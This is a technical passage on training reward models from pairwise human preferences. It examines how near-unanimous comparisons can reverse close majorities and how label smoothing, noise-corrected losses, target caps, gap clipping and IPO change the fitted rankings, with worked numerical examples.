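The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups similar predictions and compares each group's average prediction with how often the predicted outcome occurred. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) computed it for reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model scores four responses to each prompt. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, and this link was stronger for safety and staying on topic than for mathematics and precise instructions. The study did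 not separate close comparisons from lopsided ones.

Without that separation, a model can be well calibrated and still reverse many majorities. In the earlier example, annotators prefer the cited response 99 to 1 in one pair and the uncited response 55 to 45 in the other nine. The model predicts a 50.4% win rate for the cited response in every pair, which matches its average win rate across all ten. The expected calibration error is zero, yet the model reverses nine of the ten majorities. The developer should therefore group pairs by their estimated win rates instead of by the model's predictions.

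Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) measure calibration in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* as the squared difference between the predicted and true shares of votes for each pair, averaged over pairs. Their predictions come from a collection of reward models, but the measure also works for one. They point out that using observed vote shares in place of true ones biases the estimate. If a pair has n votes and a true share of p, sampling noise adds p(1 − p)/n on average. With four votes and a true share of 55%, this is 0.062, about the squared error of a model that is wrong by 25 percentage points. Subtracting s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the observed share, removes the bias, but this requires at least two votes per pair.

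Two reward models can have almost the same accuracy but very different calibration. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on vote shares and on majority labels, then tested them on human preferences from another benchmark. For Llama-3.2-3B trained on PersonalLLM, accuracy was 59.2% with vote shares and 59.5% with majority labels, but the average losses were 0.729 and 1.251, respectively. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.693, so both models were overconfident, and the one trained on majority labels was much worse. Training on vote shares also produced smaller reward gaps.

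### Refit with less weight on near-unanimous pairs

The last check is to change the training data and see whether any close pairs switch order. Retraining a large network several times takes a lot of compute, so it is reasonable to first keep the representation fixed and refit only the last layer, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

The earlier spelling example, with its 99% pair, its 80% pair and 20 judgments on the close pair, shows what to expect. In the close pair, 55% of people prefer two examples to corrected spelling, so any positive lead in the table means the model ranks that pair in the wrong order.

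| Change before refitting | Lead of the corrected draft |
|---|---|
| None | +0.19 |
| 99% pair at half weight | +0.08 |
| 99% pair at a tenth of its weight | −0.10 |
| 80% pair at half weight | +0.09 |
| 80% pair at a tenth of its weight | −0.10 |
| 99% pair recorded as 96%, at full weight | −0.03 |
| 80% pair recorded as 77%, at full weight | +0.30 |

Cutting the weight of either the near-unanimous pair or the 80% pair to a tenth removes the reversal, because either change gives the 20 judgments on the close pair more influence relative to the rest of the data. The refit therefore doesn't show that the near-unanimous pair was responsible. Testing that requires a control in which other pairs lose the same amount of weight. Only if down-weighting near-unanimous pairs produces more switches than the control is there evidence that those pairs are responsible.

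The last two rows are a sharper test, since they keep the number of judgments the same and move one win rate three points towards an even split. Moving the 99% pair's win rate removes the reversal, while moving the 80% pair's makes it worse, so the extreme win rate matters here.

For a full network, the developer should also retrain on the same data with different random seeds, since close pairs will sometimes switch order even when only the seed changes. The useful result is a list of close pairs that switch consistently and have enough judgments to show which response the majority prefers.

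### Check whether the reversals were avoidable

Some reversals are unavoidable because no choice of coefficients satisfies all the majorities. Nasipuri and colleagues' method can test for this. It gives each response a reward of θ·x plus its own correction, and requires the preferred response to lead by a small margin in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majorities form loops, the method orders the responses by how many others beat them and drops the majorities that contradict this order, which never removes a unanimous pair. It then finds the coefficients, each between −1 and 1, that need the smallest total correction. This is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably.

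For example, suppose three responses have feature values of 0, 1 and 2, and people rank the middle one first and the lowest one last. No linear reward can put the middle response first, but with a coefficient of 1, adding a correction of just over 1 to that response's reward reproduces their ranking.

If the corrections are all zero, the coefficients alone satisfy every remaining majority, so if a Bradley–Terry fit reverses any of them, that error was avoidable. Nonzero corrections are harder to interpret because the required margin may have been too large.

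New responses have no corrections, so a deployed reward model can use only θ. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty for each pair where θ·x alone is below the margin.

The earlier results on 500 questions from the Machine Deliberation data come from this second version. Across the unanimous and majority pairs combined, the Bradley–Terry fit reverses 17.51% and the new method reverses 1.39%, or about 92% fewer. The 16.12% reduction reported in the paper is the difference in percentage points.

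The comparison is not entirely fair because it uses the same pairs for fitting and testing. With 768 coefficients for at most 3,000 pairs, a method that directly penalises reversals can remove many of them without generalising to new pairs. Both methods also restricted their coefficients to between −1 and 1. This has little effect on the new method, whose margin is only 0.00001, but it may keep Bradley–Terry gaps well below their targets. The optimiser stopped after at most 100 iterations, so it may not have reached the best fit.

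The results with fewer features are more relevant to near-unanimous comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each method reverses.

| Features | Unanimous, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous, new method | Other majorities, Bradley–Terry | Other majorities, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| 250 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 26.4 | 16.1 |
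| 768 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 22.7 | 1.7 |

With 150 to 500 features, the Bradley–Terry fit reverses fewer unanimous pairs than the new method but more of the others. The new method penalizes a shortfall equally on 3–2 and 5–0 pairs, so we would expect this pattern if Bradley–Terry gives lopsided pairs more weight. But any rule that takes the size of a majority into account would tend to produce the same pattern, so the table does not show that the weight is excessive. With all 768 features, the new method does better on both kinds of pair.

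Nasipuri and colleagues also simulated 11 people ranking 50 responses with 25 random features. The new method again produced fewer reversals, and its advantage grew as people's rankings became more varied.

### No direct test in a large reward model

No study appears to isolate the win rate as the cause of reversals in a large reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chatbot models trained on user traffic, comes close. Three annotators judged each pair, and the developers trained reward models either on the unanimous pairs alone or on all the pairs with one randomly chosen label each. They concluded that data with less agreement can still train a model effectively. But the unanimous pairs are a subset of the full set, so the two training sets probably differed in size and content as well as agreement. The experiment also measured only overall accuracy and did not count reversed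 close pairs.

A direct test could use artificial labels. Researchers would take a fixed set of real response pairs, assign a win rate to each, and draw labels at those rates. They would then raise the win rate for one group of pairs from 90% to 99%, keeping the responses and the number of labels the same. After retraining the reward model with several seeds, they would count how many close pairs outside the group switch order.

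## Using label smoothing

In the spelling example, recording the near-unanimous comparison as 96% instead of 99% removed the reversal. Label smoothing makes a similar change to every pair at once. It trains the reward model as if someone had flipped each label with probability ε, where ε is below one half. A win rate of p then becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), or

smoothed win rate = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

A unanimous pair gets a smoothed win rate of 1 − ε, so its target gap is ln((1 − ε)/ε) instead of infinity.

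| ε | Target, 100% pair | Target, 99% pair | Target, 55% pair | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 4.60 | 0.20 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 3.90 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 2.77 | 0.18 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 0.16 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 0.12 | 11 |

At ε = 0.1, the 99% pair loses more than half of its target and the 55% pair loses a fifth.

*GRAM* (2025), which trains a language model to predict which of two responses people prefer, writes the smoothed loss for a single label as the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty of ε times the gap, g. The penalty lowers the label's gradient weight from σ(−g) to σ(−g) − ε. With ε = 0.1, the weight drops from 0.50 to 0.40 at zero gap and from 0.12 to 0.02 at a gap of 2. Above a gap of 2.20 the weight is negative, so training on the label narrows the gap. Smoothing subtracts the same amount from every pair's weight, which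 removes a far larger share from confident pairs. Xie and colleagues describe smoothing as a uniform reduction in the size of the updates, but it is uniform only in absolute terms.

The smoothing setting means different things in different code. In PyTorch's general cross-entropy loss, a setting of 0.1 puts a weight of 0.1 on a uniform distribution over the classes and the rest on the label. With two classes, half of that 0.1 goes back to the correct label, so ε is 0.05 and the limit is 2.94. Preference-training code in PyTorch's documentation uses the setting as ε, so a setting of 0.1 makes the limit 2.20.

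An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a library that trains language models on preferences, says that the label-smoothing setting produces the smoothed loss. The current edition describes the setting only for two other losses, one of which corrects for label noise in the opposite direction from smoothing. You can quickly check which loss you have by computing it for a single label at several reward gaps. With smoothing, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε).

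### Which rankings smoothing can change

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

smoothed win rate − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

Every centred win rate therefore shrinks by the same factor. To see what this does to the fit, write the total loss in two parts:

total loss = Σ n ln(e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2)) − (1 − 2ε) θ·S

Here g = θ·d is a pair's reward gap, and S = Σ n(p − ½)d is the same sum as before, now with one entry per feature. The first part grows with the size of the gaps. People's choices enter only through S, and smoothing just multiplies S by 1 − 2ε.

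When every response has its own score and every pair has the same number of judgments, smoothing never changes the ranking. The fit ranks responses by their smoothed Borda scores, which are ε + (1 − 2ε) times the original scores and so keep the same order. In the three-player game, where player 1 beats each opponent 55% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 99% of the time, smoothing with ε = 0.1 reduces player 2's lead over player 1 from 0.51 to 0.39, but player 2 still wrongly ranks above player 1. To come out ahead, player 1 still needs more than 4.4 times as many comparisons with player 2 as each other pair has, because smoothing shrinks both sides of that condition by the same factor.

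Label smoothing doesn't change the ranking of a model with one shared feature either. The coefficient has the same sign as S, and smoothing multiplies S by a positive number, so the sign stays the same. In the citation example, the coefficient falls from 0.94 to 0.74 at ε = 0.1, but the cited joke still scores higher than the one most people prefer.

Label smoothing can change the rankings when the model has several features. As ε approaches one half, all the fitted reward gaps approach zero, and for small gaps maximum likelihood nearly matches a least-squares fit to the centred win rates. Smoothing therefore moves the direction of the coefficients from the unsmoothed maximum-likelihood fit towards the least-squares fit, which follows the linear counting standard, and ε sets how far it moves.

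A reward model fitted with label smoothing can still violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, because the smoothed loss meets the conditions of Ge and colleagues' theorem. The loss is strictly convex, and at zero gap it still falls as the model moves toward ranking the pair correctly.

### Smoothing the spelling data

The spelling data have 100 judgments on the 99% pair, 100 on the 80% pair, and 20 on the close pair. In the close pair, 45% of people prefer the corrected draft to the one with two examples, so the fit ranks that pair correctly only if it assigns a lower value to a spelling correction than to two examples.

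Suppose that the model gives the close pair a gap of exactly zero. The conditions at the optimum are then

σ(θ₁) = ½ + 0.48(1 − 2ε)

σ(θ₂) = ½ + 0.32(1 − 2ε)

with θ₁ = 2θ₂. They hold together when 1 − 2ε = 0.902, so the reversal disappears at ε ≈ 0.049.

If 55% of people instead prefer the corrected draft to the one with two examples, and the other preferences stay the same, the unsmoothed fit correctly ranks the corrected draft first. The factors 0.48 and 0.32 become 0.50 and 0.28, and the gap reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.19. With stronger smoothing, the fit ranks the draft with two examples first, even though most people prefer the corrected one.

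| ε | Corrected draft's lead if 45% prefer it | Corrected draft's lead if 55% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.19 | +0.51 |
| 0.02 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| 0.05 | −0.003 | +0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| 0.2 | −0.14 | −0.005 |
| 0.3 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

Any ε between about 0.05 and 0.19 gives the right order in both cases, but finding that range requires already knowing the win rates. The correction is also weak, because smoothing shrinks all the gaps while it reorders the drafts. In the 45% case, the draft with two examples never leads by more than about 0.14.

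Smoothing also has to lower the near-unanimous comparison further than the earlier one-pair change did. An ε of 0.031 moves it from 99% to 96%, which was enough to remove the reversal when no other pair changed. But smoothing also moves the 80% pair to 78%, which lowers the value of an example and helps preserve the reversal. The reversal doesn't disappear until the near-unanimous comparison has fallen to 94%. A cap that affects only extreme pairs leaves the 80% pair unchanged.

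If the hundred people judge all six pairs of drafts equally often, no amount of smoothing helps. Maximum likelihood and least squares both reverse the close pair. Between these two extremes, a tie would require the corrected draft's win rate over the plain one to be below one half while its coefficient was positive, which is impossible.

### A penalty on large coefficients

Developers often restrain a model by adding (λ/2)|θ|² to the total loss, where |θ| is the length of the coefficient vector. This penalty also shrinks the gaps, but it leads to a different limit than smoothing does. When λ is large, the penalty outweighs the first part of the loss and the coefficients are close to S/λ, which points in the direction of the first gradient step from zero.

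In the spelling data, S is (48, 32), which makes a correction worth 1.5 examples. Least squares gives 1.72 and maximum likelihood gives 2.12. A penalty with λ above about 1.4 removes the reversal. If 55% of people prefer the corrected draft, a penalty with λ above about 8.4 creates one.

The penalty can remove the reversal even where smoothing fails. With 100 judgments on each of the six pairs, S is (93, 81), and the reversal disappears once λ exceeds about 76. But this depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose the model counts examples in pairs, so that two examples have a feature value of 1. The coefficient must then be twice as large to give an example the same value, which incurs a larger penalty. With the original three pairs, a correction is now worth six examples in the limit instead of 1.5, and the reversal returns. Smoothing gives the same ranking in either unit. In a neural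 reward model, the units are the scales of the features in its representation, which no one chose with the penalty in mind.

When every response has its own score and every pair has the same number of judgments, the penalty, like smoothing, doesn't change the ranking. It also doesn't change the sign of a single shared coefficient.

Xie and colleagues tested a related method that penalises extreme rewards in each training batch instead of large coefficients. For gemma-2b-it, average accuracy on RewardBench was 72.23% with the penalty and 72.25% without it. Accuracy rose by about one point on Safety and fell by about one point on Reasoning.

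### Smoothing as a treatment for wrong labels

Most papers justify label smoothing by label noise and do not mention near-unanimous comparisons. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) traces the version for direct preference optimization (DPO) to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. The reasoning is that if a label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the model should give only 90% probability to the response the label favours, so training should stop widening the gap between the two responses once the model reaches that probability.

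Smoothing to account for annotator error makes sense for a single label, but across many labels the data already include those errors. If annotators choose the wrong response at random with probability ε, a true win rate of p is observed as ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which is the smoothing formula. Smoothing these labels therefore shrinks the win rates toward 1/2 a second time.

Chowdhury and colleagues therefore propose a corrected loss that does the reverse. They take 1 − ε times the loss on the label as recorded, subtract ε times the loss on the flipped label, and divide by 1 − 2ε. On average, this equals the loss on the clean labels. The target win rate becomes

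(observed win rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With a flip rate of 10%, the win rates and target gaps are as follows.

| | 99% pair | 55% pair |
|---|---|---|
| True preference | 99.0%, gap 4.60 | 55.0%, gap 0.20 |
| After random flips | 89.2%, gap 2.11 | 54.0%, gap 0.16 |
| Flipped, then smoothed | 81.4%, gap 1.47 | 53.2%, gap 0.13 |
| Flipped, then corrected | 99.0%, gap 4.60 | 55.0%, gap 0.20 |

The corrected loss restores the large targets that noise had shrunk. A developer should want this if the Bradley–Terry model is true, but it makes near-unanimous comparisons more likely to reverse close ones. In the original spelling data, correcting for a flip rate of just 1% raises the corrected draft's lead from 0.19 to 0.26.

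Smoothing subtracts ε from each label's gradient weight, whereas the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 10%, the correction adds 0.125, so the gradient keeps widening the reward gap however large it already is. If a flexible model can fit the labels perfectly, the corrected loss has no lower bound, so training needs some other limit on the gaps.

Correcting for label noise also requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for the trained model under which training with noise rate ε needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as clean training, or 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

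Both methods treat a flip as equally likely on every pair. Repeated judgments can test this, because uniform flips at rate ε would keep the expected share of labels favoring either item at or below 1 − ε. In the spelling data, 99 of 100 people agreed on one pair. If 5% of labels were flipped, the chance of seeing at most one dissenter would be only 4%. So 0.05 is not a believable estimate of the error rate in these data, and a developer who smooths them with ε = 0.05 is choosing how much weight to give strong agreement.

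### Smoothing uncertain pairs more

A constant ε smooths all pairs equally. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, propose smoothing each pair according to how uncertain its label is. A single label gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. With ε = 0 the estimate is right on average but varies a lot, and with ε = ½ it doesn't vary, but only because it no longer depends on the label. The best compromise depends on the win rate q and on how one measures the error. They derive two simple rules, ε = min(q, 1 − q) and ε = 2q(1 − q). Under either rule, a pair with a 99% win rate gets very little smoothing, and a pair with a 55% win rate gets almost the maximum.

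The first rule changes a centred win rate of c to 2c². The 99% pair keeps 0.480 of its 0.49, while the 55% pair falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The 55% pair's initial pull therefore drops from about a tenth of the 99% pair's to about a hundredth. With one shared feature, it would take 97 close comparisons to outweigh the 99% pair instead of ten. In the spelling data, this rule raises the corrected draft's lead from 0.19 to 0.69.

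So the rule worsens the reversals that constant smoothing sometimes removes. It is meant for a different problem, learning steadily from single labels when there are few of them. In simulated logistic regressions with 20 to 500 features and at most 1,000 training examples, it had a lower average test loss than ordinary maximum likelihood. Since real win rates are usually unknown, Huang and colleagues estimate each label's reliability during training from how often the model's predictions at that confidence level have matched the labels. A pair's smoothing then depends on the model's prediction, so the calculation for the spelling data describes the ideal rule, not their full algorithm.

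### Experiments with smoothing

The available experiments measure overall accuracy or the quality of the final language model, and their results conflict. None of them measures how many close pairs are reversed.

The most relevant test is a baseline in Xie and colleagues' study of representation distance. They trained reward models on 80,000 pairs with ε = 0.1. The table gives the models' RewardBench accuracy in percent.

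| Category | gemma-2b-it, no smoothing | gemma-2b-it, smoothed | Llama-3.2-3B, no smoothing | Llama-3.2-3B, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.25 | 93.85 | 95.53 | 95.53 |
| Chat-Hard | 40.35 | 37.72 | 49.89 | 49.78 |
| Safety | 77.97 | 75.95 | 81.69 | 79.73 |
| Reasoning | 75.41 | 72.28 | 71.70 | 72.52 |
| Published average | 72.25 | 69.95 | 75.24 | 74.39 |

Smoothing lowered the average for both models. The Llama model's drop is about 0.3 points, rather than 0.85, when measured from the corrected unsmoothed average of 74.70. Xie and colleagues did not repeat the smoothed runs with other random seeds, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance.

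Their explanation is that smoothing further weakens the already small updates for pairs with similar responses, which are common in Reasoning. The gemma results fit this, since Reasoning fell the most, but the Llama results do not, because Reasoning rose while Safety fell by two points. A combined run on gemma supports the explanation better. Adding smoothing to NormBT, their distance-weighted loss, barely changed the average (73.46, against 73.57 without smoothing), and Reasoning reached 80.96. Most of the damage smoothing did to the ordinary loss disappeared once pairs with similar responses got larger updates.

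This is weak evidence against smoothing in general. A single epoch of training leaves little overfitting for smoothing to prevent, and the study reports only one value of ε.

*GRAM* reaches the opposite conclusion, calling smoothing "critical" for its own reward models, though it notes that smoothing has often done little for language models. Its reward models predict a preference between two responses. Their gap is the difference between the scores of the two possible labels, which need not be the difference between two separate rewards, so the result may not carry over to a model that scores responses one at a time.

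In older experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues compared smoothing with their corrected loss. They used 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped, to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave the true rewards, which had the following averages after training.

| Training method | Clean labels | Noisy labels | Noisy, smoothed | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
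| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing hurt DPO but helped when there was a separate reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite Wang and others (2024), who found that reward models trained with the smoothed loss led to better results than ordinary ones on noisy data.

However, the film-review test is poorly suited to studying close comparisons. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in true reward and always labelled the better review as preferred before adding flips. Every pair therefore had the same win rate of about 60%, and there was no conflict between lopsided and close pairs. With ε matched to the flip rate, the target gap is only 0.08 for smoothing, 0.41 for ordinary DPO, and infinite for the correction. Since the labels were unanimous before the flips, the correction had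 a large advantage. Its average pull at the start of training is also 25 times as strong as smoothing's, which can matter when all methods train for the same number of steps.

They also tested DPO on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset without adding noise. Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses improved over the starting model's by 45.78% with ordinary DPO, 39.16% with smoothing and 51.20% with the correction. The three methods ranked in the same order on GPT-2 Large. They chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for the corrected loss and used the same value for smoothing, which might have done better with a different one.

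More recent work has moved towards noise that differs from label to label. *RE-PO* (ICLR 2026) identifies annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile feedback as sources of noise. It estimates how likely each label is to be correct and reweights the loss accordingly. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li study mislabelling and uncertainty as separate kinds of noise. They analyse models after a limited number of training steps instead of assuming that training has converged, and describe how performance on new data declines as the noise rate rises.

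*ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies find noise levels of 20% to 40%, but its definition of noise includes ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. If 45 of 100 people sincerely prefer the less popular response, their labels are not mistakes. A method that gives less weight to labels it estimates are unlikely to be correct could discount this minority and turn a close comparison into a lopsided one. Such figures also don't justify setting ε = 0.3, which would reverse the close pair in the version of the spelling data that ordinary maximum likelihood gets right.

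### Choosing ε

Before choosing a value, it helps to check whether smoothing can make a difference. It can't change the ranking when responses have separate scores and equal numbers of judgments, and it can't change the sign of a single shared coefficient. For a reward model with many features, one way to check is to refit the last layer to the centred win rates by least squares, which approximates very heavy smoothing. If a reversal persists in that fit, smoothing is unlikely to remove it, and time is better spent collecting more judgments or improving the features.

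If the developer has good evidence of random labelling errors and wants to recover the true win rates, the corrected loss is the right tool. Smoothing is for limiting the influence of extreme agreement. In that case one can start from the largest gap G that a unanimous pair should be able to ask for, and set

ε = 1 / (1 + e^G)

A limit of 4 gives ε = 0.018, and a limit of 3 gives 0.047. Trying ε values of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 covers the range in which the targets of near-unanimous comparisons change most. Values of 0.2 or more bring the ranking close to the least-squares one, so using them requires a reason to prefer linear counting. The learning rate needs separate tuning for each ε because smoothing makes the updates smaller.

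The choice of ε should depend on fresh judgments of the close pairs that switch order. A switch alone isn't evidence of an improvement, since the same ε can correct the order of some pairs and make others wrong. If moving from ε = 0 to ε = 0.05 switches 50 close pairs, collecting 20 new votes on each gives 1,000 judgments. The share that agrees with the new order has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish an average of 55% from 45%, even though 20 votes give little information about any one pair.

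Test labels should stay unsmoothed, and the developer should follow three further quantities as ε rises:

- The share of unanimous and near-unanimous pairs that the model gets wrong. Smoothing reduces their influence, and a reversal there is harder to defend than one on a 55% pair.
- Calibration. A smoothed model underestimates agreement by design. If it matches its targets, (σ(g) − ε)/(1 − 2ε) recovers the original win rate, so a prediction of 89.2% at ε = 0.1 means 99%. A result above 100% means that the gap has passed its limit.
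- The spread of the rewards. At ε = 0.1, the spelling coefficient falls from 3.49 to 2.08. With the same settings, the next stage of training will then change the language model less, which can look like an effect of better rankings. Comparing language models that have drifted equally far from their starting point avoids this confusion.

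## Using caps, clipped gaps and margins

Label smoothing shrinks every win rate's distance from one half by the same factor. A developer who suspects only the near-unanimous comparisons may prefer to change those alone. Of the four changes to the loss that seem to do this, two can make the problem worse.

The table shows the gradient weight of a pair with win rate p ≥ 1/2 and reward gap g ≥ 0. The last two columns give the weight when p = 0.99.

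| Change | Gradient weight | At a gap of 0 | At a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p − σ(g) | 0.49 | 0.008 |
| Target cap at 95% | min(p, 0.95) − σ(g) | 0.45 | −0.032 |
| Gap clipping at 3 | p − σ(g) up to a gap of 3, then 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Clipping only the predicted gap at 3 | p − σ(min(g, 3)) | 0.49 | 0.037 |
| Added margin of 1 | pσ(1 − g) − (1 − p)σ(1 + g) | 0.72 | 0.037 |

At a gap of 4, the model gives the preferred response a 98% chance of winning. The cap narrows this gap, and gap clipping leaves it unchanged. The last two changes keep widening it, pushing more than four times as hard as the ordinary loss does.

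### Capping the target

A target cap replaces win rates above c with c and those below 1 − c with 1 − c, leaving the rest unchanged. This limits the target gap to ln(c/(1 − c)), which is 2.94 for a cap of 0.95.

In the spelling data, the cap affects only the 99% pair. When the close pair's gap is exactly zero, the conditions at the optimum are

σ(θ₁) = c − 0.01

σ(θ₂) = 0.82

with θ₁ = 2θ₂, which gives c ≈ 0.964. A cap at 0.97 leaves the corrected draft ahead of the draft with two examples by 0.04, and a cap at 0.95 puts it behind by 0.09, as the majority wants.

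A cap can also be too low. If 55% of people prefer the corrected draft, a cap below about 0.916 wrongly ranks the examples first. A cap between 0.916 and 0.964 therefore gives the right order in both versions, but finding that range again requires knowing the win rates.

Caps can fix some reversals that smoothing cannot, such as the one that occurs when the hundred people judge all six pairs of drafts. Removing that reversal takes a cap below about 0.825, which is drastic because it treats 99% agreement almost like 80%. A cap can also change the sign of a single shared coefficient. In the example with one 99% pair in favour of citations and nine 55% pairs against, any cap below 0.95 makes the coefficient on citations negative.

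The three-player game needs a much lower cap, because player 2 ranks first whenever its win rate against player 3 is above 65%. A cap below 65% would prevent this, but in a larger dataset it would also erase the difference between a 65% majority and a unanimous one.

Capping requires an estimate of each pair's win rate. If every pair has one label, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, and a cap at c changes these to 1 − c and c, which is the same as label smoothing with ε = 1 − c. With a few votes per pair, a cap at 0.95 lowers the target reward gap for a 4–0 vote from infinity to 2.94 and doesn't change the target for a 3–1 vote.

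The cap also reduces the influence of unanimous preferences, some of which already have too little. In an example from Ge and colleagues, everyone prefers C′ to C, but the fitted model ranks C above C′ because their features barely differ, and a cap reduces that pair's influence further.

### Clipping the gap inside the loss

Gap clipping limits the reward gap to between −G and G before computing the log-likelihood. Beyond those limits the log-likelihood is flat, so the pair stops affecting the fit.

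In the spelling data, the ordinary fit gives the 99% pair a gap of 3.49. With a limit G of 2.8, the gap stops there, and the draft with two examples leads by 0.10. The reversal disappears when G is below 3.03, which is twice the value of an example when the close pair ties. Below about 2.57, the 99% pair no longer affects the fit, and the model fits the other two pairs exactly.

This method has two drawbacks. One is that clipping removes the gradient from dissenting labels when the gap exceeds the limit. If the model gives a 55% pair a gap of 5, the ordinary gradient weight is −0.44, because 45% of the labels contradict the model's confident prediction. With a limit of 3, the weight is zero, so the pair can't correct the overconfidence. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round by more than 3 gets no correction either.

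The other drawback of clipping is that the optimization problem is no longer convex, so the log-likelihood can have several peaks instead of one. When the gaps in the three-player game are clipped at 0.5, for example, player 2 leads player 1 by 0.05 in one solution, and player 1 leads by 0.20 in another. The second solution has the higher clipped likelihood, but training that starts from equal ratings and takes small steps ends at the first.

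A one-sided version avoids both costs. For each label, it clips the chosen response's lead from above only:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−min(lead, G)))

A label stops affecting training once the model agrees with it by G, but a label that the model contradicts keeps its full effect. This loss is convex in the gap, and on the spelling data it has the same threshold of 3.03. It also works with single labels. A model flexible enough to fit every label can stop widening the gaps once they all reach G, whereas it would otherwise widen them forever.

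### Clipping only the predicted gap

Gap clipping differs from a rule that limits the gap when computing the prediction but still updates the rewards. Chess has used this second kind of rule for decades. FIDE, the international chess federation, counts a rating difference of more than 400 points as 400 when it calculates the expected score. On the usual Elo scale, 400 points correspond to a reward gap of 2.30 and an expected score of 91%.

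Suppose a strong player scores 99% against opponents rated 800 points lower. The limit on rating differences sets the expected score at 91%, so with the multiplier of 10 used for top players, the player gains about 0.8 points per game on average. The player would still gain rating on average if the difference were larger. In October 2025 FIDE stopped applying the limit to players rated 2650 or higher, so the full difference now counts for them.

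In a reward model, the gradient weight becomes p − σ(G) once the gap passes G. If p is above σ(G), the weight stays positive, and only conflicting comparisons can stop the gap from growing. With G = 3, the spelling coefficient rises from 3.49 to 4.45, and the corrected draft's mistaken lead grows from 0.19 to 0.56. With G = 2, the coefficients never converge.

A developer could get this behaviour by accident, for example from custom gradient code that clamps the prediction but passes the gradient through to the rewards. A simple test is to give one pair a gap well above the limit and check that its gradient is zero.

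### Keeping the drift penalty effective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues want finite targets for a different reason. They are concerned with the later stage of training, when a penalty of strength τ is supposed to keep the language model close to its starting point.

If the starting model produces two responses equally often, ideal training makes the odds in favour of the preferred one e^(g/τ), where g is the reward gap and τ is the strength of the penalty. For a pair with a 99% win rate, the matching gap is 4.60, and a strong penalty of τ = 10 keeps the odds at 1.6 to 1. If all the annotators agree, even if there are only a handful of them, the matching gap is infinite, and so are the odds, however strong the penalty is.

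Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that a separate reward model gives some protection because in practice it underfits and never reaches the infinite reward gap. DPO lacks that protection because it has no separate reward model. They trained small policies on three responses, comparing each pair once, with results that ranked the responses consistently. DPO put all its probability on the winner at every penalty strength they tried.

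Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. The loss on a label is proportional to

(h − 1/(2τ))²

so even a unanimous pair has a finite target of 1/(2τ). When people disagree, the opposing labels average out and the target becomes (p − ½)/τ, the centred win rate divided by τ. With τ = 0.1, the targets are 5.0 for a unanimous pair, 4.9 for a 99% pair and 0.5 for a 55% pair. The last step from 99% to 100% now adds only 0.1.

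These targets follow the linear counting standard. With a linear reward, the squared loss gives the same ranking as the least-squares fit to the centred win rates. For the spelling data, that ranking is correct when people judge three pairs and incorrect when they judge all six.

IPO doesn't fix the three-player game either. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) shows that, apart from any preference the starting model already had, IPO ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses the developers sampled. The paper also proves that for any fixed way of sampling, IPO fails under some preferences to rank a response first even though it beats every other. IPO does preserve the order under a condition the paper calls strong transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. The three-player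 game violates this, because player 1 beats player 3 only 55% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 99% of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that if some response beats all the others, a suitable choice of sampling always puts it first. In the three-player game, player 1 comes first if player 3 supplies less than about 10% of the responses.

In one example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, a near-unanimous comparison seems to decide which of four responses DPO chooses. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. In the researchers' runs at τ = 0.1, DPO chose the first response and IPO chose the fourth. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win rate.

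The win rates alone don't explain DPO's choice. If all pairs appear equally often, the exact Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score, which is 0.75 for the fourth response and 0.50 for the first, so DPO should also have chosen the fourth. Uneven sampling or incomplete training could explain why it didn't, so this example is weak evidence against the log-odds scale.

### Adding a margin

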